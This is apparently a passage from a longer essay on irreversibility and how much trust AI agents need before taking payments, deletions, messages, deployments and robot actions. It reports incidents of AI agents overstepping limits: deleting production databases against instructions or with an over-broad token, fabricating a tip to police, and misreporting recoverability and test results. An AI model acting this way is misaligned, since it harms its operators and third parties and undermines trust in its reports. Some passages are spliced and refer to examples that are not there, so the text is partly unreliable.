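Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues against strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. He calls such a principle "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle rules out all of them.

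Climate policy has the same structure. In the 2008 essay, Sunstein reports the American judge Richard Posner's view that cutting emissions early is like buying an option, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere so long that delay is practically irreversible. But a power company can't recover the money it spends on cleaner plants either, and some economists have concluded that uncertainty is a reason to invest less. Irreversibility can't settle the matter when both choices carry irreversible losses, so Sunstein compares their likelihood and size. He thinks the losses from climate change are large enough to justify the investment.

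The calculation can account for this objection because it already includes the loss from waiting. The company cannot recover the 1 it loses from a week's delay, and in the warehouse the loss from waiting is much larger. The objection does refute the habit of assuming that a pause does no harm.

That habit is built into many controls for AI agents. An agent that wrongly decides not to raise the alarm makes no tool call, so a filter such as AgentTrust has nothing to check. The warehouse's owner needs very little trust in the agent to let it raise alarms, but a great deal to send the night watchman home and take the agent's silence to mean that all is well. A list of permitted actions covers only the decision to let the agent raise alarms.

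### One-way doors and the size of the loss

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, popularized the idea in 2016. NOBL's *How Jeff Bezos Frames Decisions for Speed and Inventiveness* reproduces his description of some decisions as one-way doors, which people should go through slowly and after much consultation because they can't go back. He says most decisions are two-way doors, so people can return if they dislike what they find. Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos* quotes him as saying that large organizations tend to use the slow process for both, which makes them sluggish and less inventive.

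In the server example, an agent that asks before merely switching a server off wastes 0.6, and one that deletes a server without asking wastes 5. If the agent isn't sure whether it will be able to switch the server back on, it should go ahead without asking only if it is at least 89% sure that it can. If the two losses were closer in size, it could go ahead with less certainty.

Bezos describes one-way doors as decisions that are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible". People who repeat the idea often drop "consequential", as Business Insider does in its summary, but irreversibility alone doesn't determine how much trust an action demands. Nobody can take back a thank-you email once the recipient has read it, yet little depends on it. A hospital's power can be restored after it is cut, but a day without electricity could be a disaster. A company that sorted actions only by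 irreversibility would require a manager to approve the email but let an agent cut the power without approval.

A defender of irreversibility can reply that the worst effects of the power cut are the ones nobody can undo. If a patient dies, the action was irreversible even if the power was restored. That is right, and it is why the definition of an irreversible action refers to relevant effects. But we then need a way to decide which effects are relevant. Sunstein points out that any action is irreversible under a narrow enough description, because time runs in one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. The thank-you email also has a permanent effect, because it takes ten seconds of its reader's time. We ignore the ten seconds and count the patient's death because of how much each matters, so deciding whether an action is irreversible already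 involves judging severity.

Sunstein likewise argues that an irreversible change warrants special precautions only if it is for the worse and large enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. On this reading, irreversibility is "a kind of amplifier" of seriousness. American courts apply a similar test to requests for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the other side from acting before the case is decided. As Sunstein describes the test, the harm the order would prevent must be serious as well as irreparable.

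The trust an action demands depends on whether it can be reversed as well as on how severe the harm would be. In the server example, losing access to the data for good would be a loss of 30 whether the agent deletes the server or switches it off. The right policy still differs between the two actions, because somebody can restore access to a server that has been switched off.

We can also keep irreversibility fixed and change the severity. Suppose deleting a different server is just as final, but gains 3 with probability 0.8 and loses 2 with probability 0.2. The odds are the same as for the first server, and deleting now is still worth 2 on average (2.4 − 0.4). But asking first is now worth only 1.4 (2.4 − 1), so the agent should delete without asking.

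A simple formula combines the two. Let S be the severity, measured as the harm a mistake would do if nobody did anything about it. Let k be the share of that harm that remains after restoration or compensation, and let u be what the repair costs. The loss from an error is then

L = k × S + u.

Deleting the first server has k = 1 and no repair, so L = 30. Switching it off has k = 0 and u = 2, so L = 2.

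For the email, k is 1, but S may be only 0.02 if it went to the wrong colleague and caused a moment's puzzlement. If a check costs 1, it isn't worth making even if every such email is wrong. Suppose the power cut would do harm of 100,000 if it were never repaired, and that 2% of that harm remains if power is restored after a day. The loss is then 2,000, even before the cost of the repair, so skipping the check makes sense only if the chance of error is below 1 in 2,000. The power cut therefore demands far more trust than the email, even though a much smaller proportion of its harm is permanent.

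Someone using the formula shouldn't multiply by an outcome's permanence if S already reflects it. For example, most people think 200 deaths from pollution are worse than 200 illnesses, partly because, as Sunstein observes, nobody recovers from death.

It also assumes that people can put the harm on a single scale, which is hard for some losses. Sunstein's second conception of irreversible harm covers one-of-a-kind things, such as a species or a particular beach. People value these differently from money, though not infinitely, and no payment can replace them. The inherited teapot was a small example. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) discusses the idea in connection with medicine and public health as well as the environment. For such losses, somebody has to judge directly how much assurance is enough, and that judgment will be hard to defend with a number.

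Often nobody knows S in advance, and then a low k is especially valuable. Suppose the company has misjudged the first server, and the harm from losing access to its data for good would be 300 instead of 30. Deleting it is then worth 8 − 60, or −52, instead of the 2 the company expected. Switching it off is still worth 7.6, provided the agent can restore it before any harm occurs. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) similarly recommends that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size or likelihood pay for an option to prevent it later. The less of a mistake anyone can repair, the more it matters how severe the mistake is and how accurately people have estimated its severity.

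## Digital actions that cannot be taken back

A copy of a computer file is as good as the original, so people can often undo a digital action perfectly. This is an advantage over physical actions and one reason to think that agents which only use software need less trust. But to undo the action, somebody must have kept a copy and must still control whatever the action changed. Neither is guaranteed when the action is a payment, a message, a deletion or a software update, all of which companies now hand to agents. People made some of the best-documented mistakes of these kinds, and an agent that took the same action would have caused the same trouble.

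### Wire transfers

Suppose the agent that paid the wrong account did so by wire in the United States. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs such transfers. The company can freely cancel its order only until its bank accepts it by carrying it out, which may take seconds. After that, the bank has to agree to the cancellation. Once the recipient's bank has also accepted the payment, the company can cancel only if the order was unauthorized or involved certain mistakes, such as a duplicate or a payment to the wrong party. Even then, the recipient's bank can generally refuse.

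Writing the right name on a payment order gives little protection, because the recipient's bank can generally rely on the account number alone if it hasn't noticed that the name and number belong to different people.

Banks send many large transfers through Fedwire, a system run by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A Fedwire payment becomes final when the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank. The Federal Reserve's newer instant payment service, FedNow, works around the clock and can get money to the recipient within seconds.

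This finality is deliberate. Someone who sells a house wants to hand over the keys without worrying that the buyer will take the money back the next morning. As long as a payer can reverse a payment, the recipient cannot be sure of keeping the money.

An agent that pays an invoice by card does nearly the same thing as one that pays by wire, but its owner may have months to dispute the payment. American law gives credit card holders 60 days from the statement to dispute a billing error, and the card networks' own rules often allow about 120 days for a chargeback, in which the customer's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank. The loss then usually falls on the merchant. A chargeback requires a recognized reason, such as goods that never arrived, so it doesn't help a company whose agent ordered the wrong thing.

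Regulators can also require compensation for a payment that cannot be reversed. Since October 2024, British banks have had to pay back up to £85,000 to most individual customers whom criminals trick into sending an instant payment, even if the criminals keep the money.

In the United States, fraud victims can ask for help from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), part of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Under IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, its recovery team sends the details of the transfer to a contact at the recipient's bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases of attempted theft, worth $1.16 billion in total, and froze $679 million (58%), according to a summary of IC3's annual report by the cybersecurity news site Security Point Break (2026).

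The rate for all fraudulent transfers is probably lower, because these are only the cases that victims reported and the team took on. Freezing money is also only the first step towards returning it. The service is meant for fraud cases, so it may help a company whose agent paid a forged invoice, but probably not one whose agent got a digit wrong.

Even a 58% chance of recovery doesn't earn an agent much freedom. In the earlier payment example, a correct payment gains 10, and a wrong one loses 30 if the bank can pull the money back and 990 if it can't. With a 58% chance of getting it back, the average loss is

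0.58 × 30 + 0.42 × 990 ≈ 433,

so the highest acceptable chance of error is 10/443, or about 2.3%. That is far closer to the 1% limit for a payment nobody can recover than to the 25% limit for one the bank can certainly pull back.

A mistaken payment can be hard to recover even from honest recipients if they are unwilling to return it, as Citibank found in August 2020. The bank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pass on $7.8 million of interest to the lenders. Instead, LexBlog recounts, it sent them over $900 million of its own money, enough to repay everything still owed on the loan. Three people approved the payment under Citibank's checking procedure, but all three misunderstood how the software handled it. The bank discovered the error the next day.

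The wires were final, so Citibank had to ask for the money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but a group of hedge funds refused to return more than $500 million. People who receive money by mistake ordinarily have to give it back, as Park (2022), one of the appeal judges, wrote in *In re*. But an exception called "discharge for value" can protect a recipient who was owed the money anyway. Revlon owed these lenders the money, though it wasn't due yet, and in February 2021 a trial judge let them keep it.

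In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit set aside the judgment and sent the case back to the trial court. Seward & Kissel's *Down to the Wire* explains that the exception covers only debts that are already due, and Revlon's loan wasn't due for another three years. The ruling that Citibank could not recover the money had stood for nearly nineteen months before the higher court held that it could, although nothing about the transfer had changed.

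Citibank could afford to spend two years in court, and it was pursuing well-known investment firms that had the money. A company whose agent wires $40,000 to a stranger may have just as good a legal claim, but the claim is worth little if the stranger has spent the money or disappeared.

### Sent messages

Most email programs that offer to "undo" sending delay the message rather than retrieve it. Gmail, for example, holds a message for up to 30 seconds, during which the user can cancel it. Apple's iMessage can remove a message from the recipient's device, but only within two minutes of sending and only if the recipient's software is recent enough, and the recipient may already have read it.

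An agent can't make someone forget an email they have read, and how much that matters depends on what they learned from it. If an agent emails a password to the wrong person, the owner can make it useless by changing it. A patient's diagnosis can't be changed that way, so if the agent emails one to the wrong person, the hospital can only ask the recipient to delete the message and keep quiet, and it can't check that they have.

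A false message raises a different problem, because a correction may arrive after people have acted on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed several cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, had done things on real websites that it shouldn't have. In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18 it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, which had a form for the public to submit information.

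The model filled in the form and submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website didn't describe the perpetrator. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, give out personal data, buy anything, or submit anything "destructive", but it had not forbidden submitting other forms.

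A false tip adds a record and deletes nothing, so it isn't destructive in the ordinary sense. A ban on "destructive" actions therefore covers deleting a file, which the owner can often restore, but arguably not sending a stranger a false statement, which may be much harder to correct. An instruction never to submit anything that an outsider would read would have been clearer here. The model could still have done nearly everything else, because filling in a form affects nobody until it is submitted. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another incident where the same was true, in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them.

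Nobody noticed the false tip for 72 days. Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on October 7. The police then searched the website's records and found the tip, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Anthropic says the cases it identified had "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of what happened, but it was luck that a spam filter caught the tip and left time to retract it before any investigator read it. If a detective had read the tip in July, they might have spent days looking for the witness or questioned people who lived on that street, and a retraction in October would have come more than eleven weeks too late to prevent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has since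 switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring catches such behavior.

### Deleted records

Deleted data can often be recovered. Google Drive, for example, keeps deleted files in a trash folder for 30 days. Many database services make regular backups and log every change, so the owner can restore the database to its state at a chosen moment. The log does the same job as the one in Gray's transaction systems, but the owner can use it after a transaction has committed.

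In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code for users. He had told the agent not to change anything for the time being. It deleted a live database anyway, with records on over 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent then told him it couldn't reverse the deletion.

The agent was wrong about rolling back. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that returns an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint. According to Vanlightly, a software engineer, Lemkin tried the feature despite what the agent had told him and got his data back. An interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, instead credits Replit with the recovery.

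If Lemkin had believed the agent's incorrect claim that the data could not be restored and started again from nothing, he might have lost the data while a usable checkpoint still existed. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and delete data that it has wrongly classed as recoverable. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the same agent reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results, which is another reason not to rely on what it tells users. An owner can check whether a deletion is reversible by deleting a test database and trying to restore it.

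Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund and said Replit would separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback feature, according to SFist (2025). In the error calculation, separating the databases mainly reduces the chance that an agent seriously damages live data, while better rollback reduces the loss by making damage easier to repair.

A second deletion depended on which route the agent took. PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the incident to April 24, 2026. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into an obstacle. Tom's Hardware quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the agent decided "entirely on its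 own initiative" to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion required a single call and took nine seconds.

The volume contained the live database. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it also contained the backups, and that the newest other copy he could recover was three months old. A backup stored with the original protects against an unwanted edit, but it is lost if someone deletes the volume that holds both.

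If Crane had deleted the same volume by hand on Railway's website, he would have had 48 hours to change his mind. According to Railway's explanation, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the website delayed deletions, but the API, a separate interface for programs, carried them out at once. The agent had found an access token, which works like a password for programs, on the user's computer and used it to call the API. The token gave it access to everything in the account, far more than the job needed.

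So deleting the same data could be undone for two days by one route and not at all by the other. Someone who graded the agent's actions based on Railway's website would have classed deleting a volume as reversible and might have let the agent do it without review.

Even the deletion through the API was not final. Railway initially indicated that it could not recover the data, and Crane was still without it after 30 hours. Tom's Hardware later reported that the company had restored it, apparently in full. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not customers set up their own, and that the way the agent deleted the volume made the backups look unavailable. Crane depended on Railway to reverse the deletion. His post about the loss had spread widely, and it is hard to know how quickly a less visible customer would have got the same help.

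Restoring the data didn't undo the disruption to the rental companies, which had spent time without it. The disruption would have been much smaller if Crane could have restored the data with a button within the first few minutes. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab advises making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

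How many mistakes a 48-hour delay catches depends on how long they go unnoticed. Suppose that a mistake takes t days to come to light on average, and that one nobody has yet noticed is equally likely to come to light in any given hour. The share of mistakes that someone notices within a window of w days is then

1 − e^(−w/t).

If mistakes take a day on average to come to light, a two-day window catches 86% of them. If they take a week on average, the same window catches only 25%, and catching 99% requires a 30-day window. PocketOS would have noticed the loss of its live database within minutes. The loss of a folder of old contracts might go unnoticed until a dispute with a supplier, so a two-day window would protect it much less.

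Longer recovery windows also have drawbacks. They require more storage, and they keep data that people may have deleted so that nobody could get it back. European law gives individuals a right to have organizations erase their personal data in many circumstances. A thief might also steal a copy kept in case of mistakes, so a company that allows more time to undo a wrong deletion also allows more time for a leak, which nobody can undo.

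### Deployed code

A company that distributes software over the internet can withdraw a faulty version almost at once, but this only stops more computers from receiving it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that used its Falcon software, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines by then.

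Falcon looks for signs of an attack, so it starts early and runs in the innermost part of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Affected machines crashed, restarted and crashed again, often before they could download the corrected file. Some recovered after several restarts, but for many others a technician had to start the machine in a special recovery mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, the technician might first have to type in a 48-digit key.

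A technician who had the key could repair a machine in a few minutes. But the update had broken the connection CrowdStrike normally used to deliver fixes, so people had to repair a great many machines one at a time, often in person. CrowdStrike said about 97% of its Windows installations were running again after six days. In the meantime, this entirely digital action had led airlines to cancel thousands of flights and hospitals to postpone operations.

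Other systems recover from the same kind of mistake without help. Many Android phones have room for two copies of the operating system. The phone installs an update on the unused copy and then tries to start from it. If that fails, it goes back to the old copy, and the owner may never notice the problem. CrowdStrike's customers had no such fallback for the company's configuration files, so their machines kept loading the file that crashed them.

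A second copy helps only when the new software visibly fails. If an update starts normally and then sends customers the wrong bills, the phone's method would not detect the error. Removing a program also does not reverse what it did while it ran. The trading firm Knight Capital could switch off its faulty software in 2012, but it was left with the trades the software had made. Even an hour can be long enough for this to matter. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that during security tests Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a published software package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems in that time.

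How much trust an agent needs to release code depends on where the code will run. If the agent updates a website on its company's own servers, an engineer can usually restore the old version in minutes, though the effects of anything visitors did in the meantime remain. If it updates software on customers' computers, the company may depend on each customer to make the repair.

### Where the ability to undo comes from

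Digital actions are easiest to undo while their effects stay inside a system that one party controls. Railway could restore the PocketOS database because it managed the equipment that held both the volume and the offsite backups. Citibank's money had gone to other institutions, and CrowdStrike's file was on its customers' machines, so neither company could finish fixing its mistake without other people's cooperation. A message cannot be taken back once someone has read it.

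An undo button often works by postponing the action. Gmail waits before sending an email, and Railway waits before deleting a volume, which gives the user time to notice a mistake before the action becomes irreversible. A 30-second pause before an email is sent bothers almost nobody, but a two-day pause before an agent can shut down a hacked server could be disastrous.

Digital actions are generally easier to make reversible than physical ones, because data is easy to copy, while nobody can keep a spare copy of a person's hand. This could support the view that physical actions need more trust. But a company needs to know whether anyone has made a particular action reversible on the system it uses. In the PocketOS case, the action was reversible through the website but not through the API, although Railway took only days to add the delay to the API afterwards.

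A company can often reduce the trust an action demands without changing the agent. Suppose an agent deletes old customer records, and a correct deletion gains 1 while a wrong one loses 500 if it is permanent. Acting without review can be worthwhile only if the chance of error is below 1/501, or about 0.2%. If the company adds a delay that lets people catch nine out of ten mistakes in time, and the delay has negligible drawbacks, the average loss from a wrong deletion falls to 50 and the limit rises to 1/51, or about 2%. Changing a setting to add this delay may be much easier than finding an agent that makes a tenth as many errors.

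An agent may be able to make earlier deletions permanent by changing a setting that can itself be changed back. Suppose an agent told to cut storage costs reduces how long a company keeps backups from thirty days to one. If the live data is intact, the company loses nothing it needs that day, and a person can restore the old setting with a click. But the older backups are gone, and if another agent deleted the wrong table three days earlier, the company can no longer recover it. Changing that setting therefore demands about as much trust as the deletions it could make permanent.

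## Physical actions that can and cannot be undone

Physical objects, unlike files, have no stored copies, so undoing a physical action means acting on the object again. This is often easy. A robot can carry a box back to where it was, reopen a door it closed or return a thermostat to its old setting. But once it has sawn through a plank or spilled ink on a carpet, no movement will restore the earlier state.

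### What undoing takes

*Reversible Execution for Robustness in Embodied AI and Industrial Robots* (Lanese, Schultz and Ulidowski, 2021) describes a programming language for factory robots that sorts operations by how a robot can undo them. An operation is directly reversible if the robot can undo it by making the same movements backwards, as when it carries a part to a new place. It is indirectly reversible if undoing it takes different movements. For example, a robot that has pushed a part across a table must grip the part before retracting its arm to bring it back. Cutting, welding and breaking are nonreversible.

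Lanese and colleagues cite a study of 13 industrial cases in which about 76% of the operations were reversible, many of them only indirectly. People can often take apart what they have assembled, but the share of reversible operations would probably be much lower in a restaurant kitchen, where most of the work is cutting, mixing and heating. A cook can stir sugar into flour in seconds, but would have to pick out every grain to separate them. Whether heating can be undone depends on the material, because a pan of water cools by itself but an egg stays cooked.

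The thesis *A Software Structure for Control and Monitoring of Flexible Automation* describes painting as a task that a robot can redo but not undo. A second coat over the wrong color is good enough for a garden fence, but not for an antique chair. A robot that saws a standard plank too short can likewise redo the job with a new plank for a few dollars.

A robot can make some physical mistakes that it cannot undo but a person can. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) models several ways for a simulated robot to get stuck. It can push an object off the table, burn out its motors, scatter grains too widely to collect, or tape a box shut before filling it. Two arms working together can drop an item into a gap that neither can reach. A person nearby could quickly pick up the item, but if the robot is working alone overnight, the item stays there until morning.

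The body does much of the work of repairing an injury. A bruise fades within weeks. A broken wrist usually heals, though some people never regain full movement, and surgeons can sometimes reattach a severed finger if the patient reaches them within hours. Nobody can undo a death. Safety standards for machinery separate injuries that normally heal from those that don't. But even someone who heals completely may have been in pain for weeks, so a robot that could break somebody's wrist still requires a lot of trust.

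### The same movement in different places

Suppose an agent switches off a heater by mistake. If an office is at 21 °C and it is 5 °C outside, the room might take twelve hours to lose half of that difference, so after twenty minutes it would still be at about 20.7 °C. A hospital incubator holds much less air and might lose half of its extra warmth in twenty minutes. If it started at 35 °C in a 25 °C ward, it would then be at 30 °C, which could endanger a premature baby. Anyone can switch either heater back on with one button, but they have hours to prevent harm in the office and perhaps only minutes in the incubator.

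Small details of a scene can matter as much. In one test in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a person tells a robot to put a phone in a bowl, which contains water. If the bowl were dry, the arm would make the same movement and the phone would be fine.

People can also change the surroundings to make an action reversible. Shaik and Venkataraman trained a simulated robot arm to move objects around a table, and nobody put back the objects it pushed off. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. The researchers then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but the arm could always recover them. Like Railway's 48-hour delay for its customers, the shelf reduced the harm from mistakes without making them less frequent.

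### Backing up and trying again

Reversible operations allow a robot to correct some of its own mistakes. *Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks* (2014) proposed that a robot should respond to an error by backing up through its program and then running forward again. Most commercial robot controllers could already step backwards, but mainly to help programmers find faults. They ran the commands in reverse order even when undoing a command required a different one. In the language that Lanese and colleagues describe, the programmer writes separate instructions for reversing such steps and marks the steps that cannot be reversed.

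Software that repeats a failed step from exactly the same state will usually get the same error. A robot's movements are imprecise, which causes many of its errors but also makes each attempt slightly different, so a peg that missed its hole may go in on the next try.

In an experiment, a robot assembled 100 copies of each of two products without a pause. It made 22 errors and corrected 18 of them by backing up and trying again. When it dropped a tube, for example, it went back to the step where it takes a tube from the feeder and picked up a new one. This didn't restore the earlier state, but the new tube worked just as well. The robot could not recover when its gripper's air hose caught on the platform. It also could not fix a bracket that a crooked screw had pushed out of line, because it could not detect the problem.

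Suppose an error costs 30 units if a person has to deal with it, and having the robot retrace its steps costs 1. If the robot corrects 82% of its errors this way, the average error costs 0.18 × 30 + 1 = 6.4 units instead of 30, so a factory can let a more error-prone robot work alone. However, the robot can go back only as far as the last irreversible step, so if it has welded a part in the wrong place, retracing its steps won't remove the weld.

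### Learning the way back

Programmers of assembly robots can mark in advance which steps are reversible, but a robot that learns by trial and error has to discover this for itself. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train such an agent in two policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. The agent uses the forward policy to attempt the task and the reset policy to try to return to the starting state.

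While it learns, the reset policy also builds up an estimate, Q_reset(s, a), of how well a return would go if the agent took action a in state s. If the reset policy is rewarded with 1 for getting back and 0 for failing, this is the probability of getting back. The agent takes an action that the forward policy proposes only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min,

where Q_min is a threshold that the researchers choose. Otherwise it drops the action and the reset policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. If Q_min is 0.4, for instance, the agent won't take a step that leaves it with a 30% chance of getting back.

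A training round therefore has the following steps:

1. The forward policy acts until it runs out of time or an early abort stops it.
2. The reset policy tries to return to the starting state.
3. If it has failed in a set number of rounds in a row, the agent asks for a hard reset, which on a real robot means that a person puts everything back.

A single estimate is unreliable in states the agent has never visited, so the researchers train several, usually 20, from different random starting points. In most of their experiments, one estimate below the threshold was enough to trigger an abort.

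In a small gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening the training. Other tests compared the method with the usual practice of a hard reset after every attempt. A simulated arm learning to push a puck to a goal learned somewhat more slowly with the method, but eventually did as well with half as many hard resets. A simulated animal learning to run on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended up running better.

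The method has two weaknesses that matter for trust. The agent can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after entering that state or a similar one a few times, which is acceptable in a simulation but not beside a person. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Q_min reflects only the chance of getting back, but a sensible threshold would also depend on the severity of the harm.

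Shaik and Venkataraman later tested Leave No Trace in harsher simulations. In one, the agent has to pass an area that pulls it inward with more force than it can exert. Nearly every test run ended inside this trap when it was at its largest, but none did in a version with the same layout and a weaker pull. A reset policy is useless once no action leads out, so the agent's safety depends entirely on staying away from the trap.

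Even a small risk of entering such a trap adds up if nobody resets the agent. If the chance is ε at each step, the chance of still being free after t steps is

(1 − ε)^t.

If each step carries a 0.1% risk of error, an agent has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error and less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000. An error rate that seems low for a single irreversible action can therefore be far too high for a robot that repeats the action all day.

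### Who puts the cube back

In a simulator, a researcher can save the whole state of the world and reload it later. Shaik and Venkataraman use this to find out whether a state is recoverable by saving it, searching for a way back, and then reloading it. No program can save and reload a real room, so people still do much of the resetting when real robots learn.

The survey by Dong and colleagues describes several recent attempts to automate resetting the scene between trials. A system called HALTER records how objects are arranged relative to one another before a trial. Afterwards, a language model plans how to restore that arrangement, and the system calls a person if a check shows that the plan failed. In *ENPIRE* (2026), the agent restores the scene with a series of tool calls. Other systems avoid resets by choosing a next task that the current scene allows, but people still have to recover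 objects that the robot drops or knocks over.

*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) measured how much time and human help a cheap robot arm needed to practice two tasks that undid each other, putting a cube in a tray and taking it out again. In its first ten-minute session, the arm made 11 attempts, succeeded in six and needed a person's help once. The failed attempts took up 56% of the time it spent on the tasks. A later experiment compared two rules for deciding what the arm should do next. One rule took up more of people's time, mostly because of cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach.

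A robot can usually undo its own movements. *CRONOS* (2026) notes that returning only the arm to its starting pose needs no human help, and in its experiments this raised the success rate of one robot model by 10 to 25 percentage points. The objects around the robot are harder to restore. *When to Ask for Help* points out that an autonomous agent may not know it has reached an irreversible state, for example by knocking something important off a table. A robot that calls for help only when it notices a problem would then carry on, and it might be too late to recover by the time anyone else noticed.

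### A separate check before letting go

LEASH is a safety layer for robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, and one of its checks is specifically for operations that may be irreversible. A planner, such as GPT-6 Astra, proposes what the robot should do, and three gates check its proposals. The task gate checks the instruction before the robot starts. The action gate checks each movement or skill before it begins. The commit gate pauses the robot mid-skill if it is about to open its gripper or pour something. At each gate, a fast AI model scores safety from 0 to 1 using the current camera images.

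In one simulated task, the robot must put a cup of water on a coaster, but a laptop is in the way. The action gate rejects a route over the laptop, so the planner finds a way around. When the cup is above the coaster, the commit gate checks the scene again before the gripper opens, because the scene may have changed since the skill began. In other tests, for example, a hand reaches into a basket while the robot is bringing a knife towards it. If the commit gate rejects the action, the robot keeps hold of the object, and the planner must find a safer action or stop.

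When a robot carries a cup and then lets go of it, LEASH applies an additional check to the release because it may be irreversible. A rule based only on whether an action is physical would treat the two actions alike. Opening a gripper is often harmless, for example when the cup is on a coaster and the robot can pick it up again. The commit gate therefore runs its check based on the type of movement, but allows or blocks the movement based on the scene.

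However, the gate approves an operation that scores above 0.3, while the other two gates require more than 0.5. If a wrong release does more harm than a wrong movement, one would expect this gate to have the higher threshold. The lower threshold may be reasonable because the operation has already passed the earlier gates, but those gates may have approved it before the scene changed.

The commit gate also covers only gripper opening and pouring, so it would not pause a robot that was about to make a cut. LEASH as a whole lowered the rate of harmful runs for every model Zhu and colleagues tested it with, but they didn't test the robots without the commit gate, so the gate's own contribution is unknown. In simulation, when the planner was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, over 99.9% of the proposals that the action and commit gates approved were safe. This is weak evidence of how well the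 gates stop bad proposals, because those two planners rarely made any.

The three gates together cost about half a cent per run and made runs less than 2% longer on average. If a run could ruin an $800 phone and the gates caught every such mistake, they would pay for themselves as long as the chance of a mistake was above about 1 in 150,000.

### Differences that matter to someone

One could object that no physical action is completely reversible. When a robot puts a box back on a shelf, the box is slightly out of its original position and has a new scuff, and the robot's motors are a little more worn. On this view, sorting physical actions into reversible and irreversible ones makes no sense.

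If every remaining difference counted, however, no digital action would be reversible either. Restoring a file uses electricity, and Lanese and colleagues recount the physicist Rolf Landauer's discovery that erasing information in a computer releases heat. People still consider the file restored, because the heat makes no difference to them. Lanese and colleagues write that many physical actions can also count as reversible "depending on the abstraction level at which they are observed". The right level depends on what people need from the object. If the owner only wants to find the box on its shelf, the robot has undone its action.

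Eysenbach and colleagues suggest a slightly different test, in which a reset succeeds if nobody can distinguish the final state from the starting one. This can be too strict, since a mug whose handle now points the other way would fail, though few people would care. It can also be too lenient. If a robot drops a surgical instrument on the floor and puts it back on the tray, the instrument looks the same but is no longer sterile. A cleaning robot that wipes a glass and returns it to the table does no harm in most homes, but if the police wanted the fingerprints on that glass, the robot has destroyed evidence that nobody can restore.

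Differences too small to matter once can also add up. A robot that moves the same box every day may scuff it only slightly each time, but it will eventually wear through the cardboard. Telrandhe and Sharma use the joint movement in each attempt as a rough measure of motor wear, although no single attempt does noticeable damage.

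## How speed and blast radius change the trust required

An undo button is worth only as much as the chance that somebody presses it in time. Suppose an agent plans a bakery's deliveries, and the vans leave at six in the morning. A good plan gains 10. A bad plan costs 10 to redo if somebody notices before six, and 1,000 in wasted bread and lost customers if nobody does. Let q be the chance that somebody notices a mistake within the recovery window, u the cost of undoing it, and F the full loss if it stands. (In the server example, q was the share of errors a reviewer catches before the agent acts.) The expected loss from an error is then

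L = q × u + (1 − q) × F,

and the highest acceptable chance of error is B/(B + L), as before.

| Chance of noticing in time (q) | Expected loss from an error | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 19.9 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 109 | 8.4% |
| 0.5 | 505 | 1.9% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

These figures are illustrative, but the pattern is similar whenever the full loss is much larger than the cost of undoing. Most of the benefit of an undo button comes from the last few percentage points of q. A bakery that catches half of its bad plans can tolerate an error rate of about 2%, hardly better than the 1% it could tolerate if it caught none.

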